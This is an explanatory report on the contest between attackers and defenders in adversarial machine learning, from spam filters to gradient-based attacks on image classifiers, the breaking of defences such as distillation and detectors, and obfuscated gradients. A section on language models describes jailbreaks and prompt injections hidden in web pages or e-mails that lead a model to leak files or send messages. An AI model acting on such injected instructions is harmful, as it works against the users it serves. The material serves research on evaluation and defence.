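# The attacker-defender race in adversarial machine learning and the disclosure of model vulnerabilities

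## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as breaking a defence?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to stop them. An attacker might reword a spam message until a filter lets it through, alter a photograph so that a classifier names the wrong object, or phrase a request so that a chatbot gives out instructions its developer meant it to withhold. The field is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the field's first publication to 2004, when researchers fooled simple spam filters by editing e-mails. The field grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it.

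Many researchers have since proposed defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong. To follow the contest between attackers and defenders, readers need to know what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as a successful attack.

### A small change, exactly defined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For image classifiers the definition is exact. Write x for the original image as a list of pixel values, y for its correct label, and δ for the change, so that the altered image is x + δ. The loss L is a number measuring how badly the model does: close to zero when it gives the correct label a high probability, large when it gives that label a low one. The attacker's problem, in the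 form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack works if the model labels x + δ wrongly. The double bars stand for a measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Researchers usually use one of three measures. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. L2 is straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. L0 is the number of pixels changed, however much each one changes. A typical budget for colour images is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

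The budget limits the size of the change so that the right answer stays the same. If x shows a panda and x + δ is close enough to x, then x + δ shows a panda too, and researchers don't need a person to label every attacked image. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", calls it a misconception that the budget exists to keep the change invisible. He describes the whole set-up as a toy game, useful to basic research because it is clear and difficult, but mostly irrelevant to practical security. His own preferred definition sets no limit on the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues defend the game on narrower grounds. They argue that a model that cannot resist small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though one that can resist them may still fail.

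### How an attacker finds the change

No one can try every combination of pixel changes, so attackers use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. They then adjust the pixels to raise the loss, leaving the model's parameters fixed. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the parameters and lower the loss.

The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient once, keep only its signs, and move every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. They named this the fast gradient sign method.

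A linear classifier shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose a model classifies an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A positive score means "seven" and a negative score means "three". If each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1 and an image scores +2, a logistic model converts that score into an 88% probability of a seven. An attacker then lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change takes 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 off the score (ignoring pixels already fully black or white, which may have no room to move). Over 784 pixels the score falls by 784 × 0.003 ≈ 2.35, to −0.35, and the probability of a seven drops to 41%. The label flips although no pixel moves by more than 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size would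 mostly cancel out, shifting the score by about 0.08.

In general the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For a fixed ε, this grows with n, so an image with ten times as many pixels, and weights of the same size, needs only a tenth of the change per pixel for the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, a change that is easy to see but leaves the digits easy for a person to read.

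The one-step attack is the best possible attack on a linear model. For a deep network it is an approximation, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it succeeds because such networks behave almost linearly. Later evidence complicates that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above explains how many tiny changes add up, but it does not fully explain how deep networks behave.

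The gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, moved each pixel by one brightness level at a time and clipped the result to keep every pixel within ε of its starting value. In their comparison on 50,000 photographs, the one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but hardly improved until ε was very large, when it badly damaged the image. The iterated attack found finer changes and fooled the model more often at every ε below 48 out of 255.

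Mądry and colleagues used a close relative, projected gradient descent, and restarted it from random points within the perturbation budget. For individual images they tried 100,000 starting points, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated points with higher loss that such attacks would not find.

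An attacker can often do all of this without seeing inside the model. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network can also fool another trained on different data. This is called transfer, and it lets an outsider train a substitute model, attack it, and send the results to the real target. Models that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights, so they share weak points. The attacker can improve the odds by training the substitute to copy the target's answers, or by attacking several substitutes at once. Goodfellow's lecture reproduces a 2016 experiment in which images crafted against four networks left a fifth, which was not used to craft them, with an accuracy between 0% and 6%.

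### The rules of the contest

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular error (a targeted attack). A burglar facing a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only if the system mistakes the burglar for an authorised user. The attacker's capabilities include the perturbation budget and the stage at which the attack happens. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks on a finished model and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

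Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. In the black-box case, it also matters whether the outputs include probabilities or just the final answer.

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography called Kerckhoffs's principle. Some secrets are still legitimate, just as an encryption key is, but Carlini and colleagues ask that they be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of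 Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, and can query the model.

This principle leads to the distinction behind most of the later disputes, between adaptive attacks and static evaluations. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. A static evaluation tests a defence only on a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defence did. Goodfellow explains the difference by who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender moves first and the attacker responds, defending becomes extremely difficult, and this is the order in the real world, where a company releases a product and other people then attack it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much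 the results of the two tests can differ. Two defences for language models let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but more than 95% of the attacks that the team adapted to them.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Researchers use two numbers to evaluate attacks and defences. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.

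Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under the worst permitted change to each input. Nobody can try every such change, so an experiment gives only an upper bound, based on the inputs it found that fool the model. Further attacks can lower this bound but never raise it. If a defence is reported to have 99% robust accuracy and a later attack reduces that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues insist that everyone should quote 80% from then on, because the original result was wrong.

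The asymmetry arises because the claim "no change within this budget fools the model" covers all changes. One counterexample refutes it, while a thousand failed attempts may show only that the attackers were unskilled or had a bug in their code. Random testing helps little, because a system that fails on one in a billion inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault in a million random trials, whereas an attacker searches for that input and can then use it repeatedly. Mathematical proof can also support such a claim, but proofs have so far covered only limited cases.

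To break a defence, an attack must stay within the defence's declared threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack that uses another measure may be useful, but it does not refute the claim. Evaluators should also combine their attacks image by image. Two attacks that each succeed on 30 out of 100 images leave a robust accuracy of 70% if they succeed on the same images and 40% if the two sets don't overlap.

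Slowing the attacker down does not count as robustness in this literature. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* dismisses a defence that only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues say much the same of a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day. A successful break also does not prove that the underlying idea is worthless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen defences, accepts that some versions of those techniques may help, but puts the burden on the defender to show this against strong adaptive attacks.

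### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models brought two further kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts the model to produce output that its safeguards should block. A prompt injection targets the user through instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. These instructions make the model act against the user's intent, for example by leaking a file or sending a message in the user's name.

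Nasr and colleagues regard both as the same problem that researchers had studied in images for a decade. The definition carries over, since the attacker still picks an input that the threat model permits and that makes the model do what it should not, but the details fit less well.

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel, and the gradient gives only a rough hint about which word to swap for which. One well-known gradient-guided method needs 500 rounds of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas an attack on an image classifier generally converges within a thousand steps. As of 2025, skilled people still regularly beat the automated methods. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) infers that tests relying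 on such methods make models look more robust than they are.

Attacks on chatbots also have no agreed limit on how far the attacker may change an input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that images needed such a limit because replacing a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog is not an attack. A chatbot should withhold dangerous instructions whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker may write anything, at any length, over many turns of conversation. Some researchers think this setting favours the defender, because never producing certain content is a simpler goal than labelling everything correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including as answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

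Then someone has to decide whether the attack worked. This is easy to check when the goal is a wrong label, and often when it is a prompt injection, for example by seeing whether an e-mail was sent. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers usually have another language model decide. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge's errors can make one system look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. If its errors lean towards "harmful" on one system and "harmless" on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%.

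An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows the requests, the judge and the number of tries. The number of tries matters as much as the judge. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, yet published studies have compared best-of-392 results with results from a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to an older open model, Llama 2, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once without a jailbreak. Some of those requests were hardly harmful to begin with, which is a further weakness of such benchmarks.

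A jailbreak or prompt injection that works on a product in daily use can do harm, unlike a misread digit in a laboratory, because anyone who learns of it can use it. It may also work on other companies' models. Whoever finds such an attack therefore has to decide whether to tell the developer, its competitors or the public, and in what order.

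## How did the first rounds of attack and defence go, up to 2017?

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers and the engineers who built spam filters fought the first rounds. Engineers trained a filter on past mail, and spammers changed their messages until they got through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Adversarial Classification* that the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. They proposed treating the contest as a game instead, using a method that works out the spammer's best response and then builds the filter that does best against it. On spam data, this filter greatly outperformed one trained in the ordinary way.

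The calculation assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn just enough about a filter to get past it. They defined the cost of a disguise as the total change to the message's features, with each unit of change in feature i weighted by aᵢ. A spammer wants the lowest-cost message that gets through, because a heavily rewritten advertisement may no longer sell anything.

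In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked the same systems under both assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues used gradients, which work on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks. Their main targets were malicious-PDF detectors that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts.

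With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. Attackers who could not see the detector's parameters did nearly as well by training their own copy on 100 files labelled by the real detector.

Neural networks seemed to hold out much better, in large part because the attack got stuck. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the network's score hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a second term that pulled the malicious file towards typical harmless ones, the attack began to succeed against the networks too. Two years later, near-zero gradients also misled the designers of a much better-known defence.

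### Deep networks and two explanations

Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to deep image classifiers. To turn an image x into one that the network labels l, they looked for a change r that would

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

with every pixel kept in its valid range. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the label l. They repeated the search with different values of the weight c to find the smallest change that worked. The attack is usually called L-BFGS, after the optimisation routine it used.

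The attack by Szegedy and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. Random noise was far less effective. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Changes designed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about one-sixteenth as large.

This was hard to reconcile with how well the networks did on new images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets", so rare that they never turn up in a test set, yet scattered so densely that almost every image has one nearby. But attacks also transferred between models. The team trained two networks on separate halves of a set of digits. Attacks made for one network, when slightly enlarged, fooled the other 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If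 the pocket explanation is right, it isn't obvious why networks trained on different data would have pockets in the same places.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the pockets explanation with the linear one described in the previous section, in which the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. They moved an image step by step along the attack direction and found that the wrong labels covered a wide, unbroken stretch. If different networks shared such directions, attacks would transfer between them. To test this, they attacked a deep network and showed the same images to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A third, strongly non-linear model matched the deep network's errors only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer,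 but not all of it.

An undefended network misread 89.4% of the attacked digits, and some obvious remedies did little to help. Averaging twelve networks left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all of them, and training on random noise left it between 86% and 90%. Training on attacked images with their correct labels worked much better, cutting the error rate to 17.9%. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of this, but their search was too slow to use at scale. The one-step attack was fast enough to supply new examples throughout training.

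Goodfellow and colleagues obtained the 17.9% figure by testing the network with the same one-step attack they had used to train it. The figure therefore showed little about the network's resistance to a better attack, which nobody could measure at the time. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues rebuilt the training method around a stronger, many-step attack.

### Defensive distillation

The defence that attracted most attention in these years was distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

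Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network into a small one. It relies on the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the network's raw scores (called logits) into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of class i,

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose that a network has only two classes and their logits are 5 and 0. At T = 1 the first class gets 99.3%, but at T = 100 it gets 51.2%. Defensive distillation has four steps:

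1. Train a network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it over the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities it gives.
3. Train a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels.
4. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a label alone. A badly written 7 might be recorded as 60% seven and 40% one, from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to discourage overconfidence and produce a smoother classifier, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

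Papernot and colleagues tested the idea with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, at most 112 of a digit's 784. They tried to make each network misread 100 images as every one of the nine wrong digits, a total of 900 attempts. The attack's success rate fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5, 1.34% at T = 20 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the researchers took as evidence that the network had become smoother.

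They acknowledged that other attacks might still work and left testing them to later research. They were more confident about adaptive attackers, arguing that existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model, so it was unclear how knowing about the defence would help an attacker, and that distillation would not start an arms race.

### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a much less favourable explanation for the tiny gradients. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual in order to give confident answers. When the temperature goes back to 1, the division stops but the large logits remain. They found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled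 one.

In the two-class network, a lead of 5 gives the losing class a probability of 0.7%, and a small change to the image noticeably alters that probability. With a lead of 500, the losing class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and for the same reason it usually stores a gradient of zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example lies very close to the image.

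The diagnosis suggested that the attacker divide the logits by 100 before computing the softmax. This restores the gradient and lets the L-BFGS attack make progress again. The fast gradient sign method still failed with this change, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) later noted that defensive distillation can be seen as a case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

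### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also built a stronger attack. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, but they replaced the usual loss. In its best-known form, the attack searches for a change δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ ).

With κ set to 0, f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit. If "seven" has the highest logit, 12, and the target "one" has 4, then f is 8. Once the two are equal, f is 0 and cannot fall further, so the search then only makes the change smaller. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this as the advantage over the earlier loss, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding higher confidence after the label has flipped. Increasing κ makes the search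 look for a change that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

Using logits also matters for ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line on the way from an image to its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. When the target is 10 units behind in a two-class network, gaining one unit raises its probability by less than 0.0001, but when the two classes are level, the same gain adds 0.23. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later on, and the search flips the label without keeping the change small. For one loss that behaves this way, they measured a gradient about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image.

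Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the attack's objective function, f, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Three that used raw probabilities made the network output a randomly chosen wrong label only 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how the search kept pixels within their valid range. The version that used logits, the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities, always succeeded.

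The finished attack, with variants for the L0, L2 and L∞ measures, succeeded on 100% of images against both ordinary and distilled networks. Distillation forced slightly larger changes, raising the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which Carlini and Wagner judged a marginal gain. Raising the temperature made the older attack fail more often, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but did not change the distance the new attack needed. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack could make a network give an image any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, the smallest change a digital image can record.

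Carlini and Wagner then broke distillation a second time, without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and tried them on a distilled one. Examples that only just fooled the first network often failed on the second, but raising the confidence parameter κ to 40 made nearly all of them transfer. A κ of 20 was enough between two undefended networks. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence attack it directly with a strong method and check whether confident adversarial examples from an undefended model transfer to it.

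### Ten ways to detect an attack

Labelling attacked images correctly proved so difficult that many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven recent papers. Three used a second neural network as the detector, and three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, and two checked whether the label stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

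Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first does not know a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on other data. The table gives results for the first two. Distances are average L2 distances. On an unprotected network, they were 2.05 for digits and about 0.2 for CIFAR-10.

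| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on digits | Always fooled; distance 2.26 on digits |
| Separate network | Catches 98% on digits | Always fooled; distance 2.31 on digits |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Fooled; distance 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
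| PCA of the image | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Fooled |
| Classifier limited to the main PCA components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | First stage catches 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | No further test needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference with 100 digits | No further test needed |
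| Density estimate on the last hidden layer | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Fooled; distance 3.81 on digits |
| Random dropout | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Fooled 98% of the time; distance 3.68 on digits, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Stops 80% of weak attacks on digits | Fooled; no extra distance |

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed even against an attacker unaware of the detector, and none withstood an attacker who knew it. Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. Against the extra-class detector, attackers who trained a copy on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Against the density-estimate detector, attackers could build a working substitute with 5% of the training data.

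Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector network by merging it with the classifier into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". They then ran their usual attack on this function, aiming for an ordinary class. An image assigned to that class had fooled both networks.

The PCA detector failed because it depended on a peculiarity of MNIST, the standard set of digit images. Attacked digits differed from clean ones in their minor components, but the difference came from the edges of the pictures. Each MNIST digit is centred in a frame, so the border pixels of clean images are nearly always exactly black, and an attack usually brightens them slightly. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

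Dropout was the only one of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner called "not completely broken". This detector runs an image through the network about 30 times, with different random parts switched off each time, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, because the measure of variation used probabilities instead of logits, which caused the same problem with c as before. They then took several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image that fooled all of them, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the image had to be about five times larger than usual but were still invisible.

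Based on these failures, Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test against strong iterative attacks, because many of the detectors had looked good only against weak ones, and to show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails. They recommended testing on more than handwritten digits. They also recommended reporting false alarms as well as detections, since a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean image but worthless if it flags many. Finally, they called on designers to publish their code, which the designers of seven of the ten methods had not done, even when asked. Carlini and Wagner admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

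### Where things stood at the end of 2017

By then attackers were clearly ahead on images. Researchers had good evidence that so many defences had looked better than they were because their designers had tested them with attacks that were weak, not adapted to the defence or easily stalled. They also knew of no built-in property that set adversarial examples apart from ordinary images. Each property the ten detectors relied on turned out to be a quirk of the data or of the attack, or something an attacker could avoid.

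Researchers still had no dependable way to tell whether a defence had held because it was strong or because the attack was badly chosen. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt to break the dropout defence, it would have looked partly successful. A proof of robustness would have settled such cases, but as of 2016 every attempt to prove a network robust had relied on approximations. It was also too early to tell whether the promising approaches, such as randomisation and Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, would survive attackers who had more time to study them.

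## Why did later defences look robust and then fail?

After 2017, designers routinely ran strong iterated attacks on their own defences, and many new defences passed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why most of them did. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to resist white-box attackers, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, as defensive distillation had. They disabled the gradient that attacks follow but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits the designers had set for attackers.

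The two defences that the attacks did not weaken both trained the network on attacked images. One of them had a claimed accuracy of only 16%, even with attacks limited to half the usual amount of change to each image.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Distillation had masked its gradients by accident, but in the seven new defences the masking followed from the design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and found three types of it.

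A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into ten binary digits, so a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or the network on every run. One defence resized each image to a random size and then randomly padded its borders. A gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next.

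Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times over, feeding each output back in. PixelDefend did this to redraw a suspicious image as a more probable one. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per step, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000.

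### A stand-in for the step without a slope

Many defences clean up the image before classifying it. Write g for the clean-up step and f for the network, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). For a single pixel, the chain rule gives

slope of the loss in x = (slope of the loss in g(x)) × (slope of g at x).

Suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.54 and 0.541 both become 0.5, so the slope of g is zero almost everywhere. The product is then zero too, so the attack never moves from its starting point.

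The attacker can still compute the first factor, which shows how the network reacts to the rounded image. And a clean-up step has to leave ordinary images roughly as they were, or the network could not recognise them. So g(x) ≈ x, and the function g(x) = x has a slope of 1. Putting 1 in place of 0 gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), computed at u = g(x).

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, including the rounding, and uses the smooth approximation only on the backward pass, to compute the gradient.

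The example at the beginning of this report used a linear classifier with 784 pixels, weights of +0.1 or −0.1, a score of +2 for "seven" and a budget of 0.03. Putting the rounding step in front of this classifier makes the true gradient zero for every pixel. The attacker can still recover the weights by using the stand-in, and then make the same changes as before. If pixel values are spread evenly, only about 235 pixels, or three in ten, are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it. But each of those jumps by 0.1, which takes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 off the score. The score therefore drops by about 2.35, to −0.35, just as it did without rounding.

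Rounding does help when pixels sit far from the thresholds. Images of handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of those two values, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the threshold at 0.5.

Against a deep network, the attacker repeats the procedure in small steps and keeps the unrounded image between them, so that changes too small to have an effect on their own add up until pixels cross a rounding threshold. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack far weaker against one defence and useless against another.

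To attack thermometer encoding, the three researchers replaced its switches with smooth ramps. The designers had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The new attack reduced this to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. It also reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined network on examples from their own weak attack, so it had never learned to resist a stronger one.

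*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that blurring and JPEG compression hardly alter unattacked images, but diffusion purifiers, which repaint the picture with an image-generating model, change them a good deal. The stand-in slope of 1 is therefore a bad guess for these purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says such defences are hard to test partly because the full gradient takes a lot of computation and the repainting is random. The paper that introduced DiffPure, a well-known purifier, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026) records 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under a newer attack, DiffBreak. But DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes and limits them by how similar the images look, not by the usual budget, so its success does not refute the original figure.

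### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Against a randomised defence, the attacker wants a change that works on most runs. Let t be the random transformation, drawn afresh each time. The attacker tries to maximise the average loss over t. An average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y),

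where E means the average over t, and t₁ to tₙ are n separate draws. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, or EOT.

Averaging works because the noise in single gradients mostly cancels out. Suppose the true average slope for a pixel is 1, and single draws scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One draw has the right sign 54% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 1 and has the right sign 84% of the time.

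The researchers who proposed the resizing-and-padding defence had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged over the patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step reduced accuracy to 0% as well.

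When a clean-up loop makes gradients vanish, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through it by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. Against PixelDefend, a differentiable stand-in for the clean-up step was enough to cut accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attacks' only partial success was against Defense-GAN, a similar defence for handwritten digits, where the attack worked 45% of the time.

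### Warning signs

A designer can often detect masking without knowing its cause, because some test results are impossible if the attack is working properly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack can follow the gradient much further, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Someone who can see the parameters is free to ignore them and run the black-box attack, so extra knowledge should never hurt. Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it: examples transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
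- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A search that knows which way is uphill should beat 100,000 blind tries.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one.

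An L∞ budget of 0.5 is effectively unlimited, because it lets the attacker turn every pixel mid-grey, so that all images look the same and no classifier can do better than guess. The designers of one defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. This was a sign of gradient masking, but they cited it as evidence against masking because accuracy had been falling steeply as the budget grew. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read paper ballots, shows the same sign, since one iterated attack left 16% accuracy although it could set every pixel to any value.

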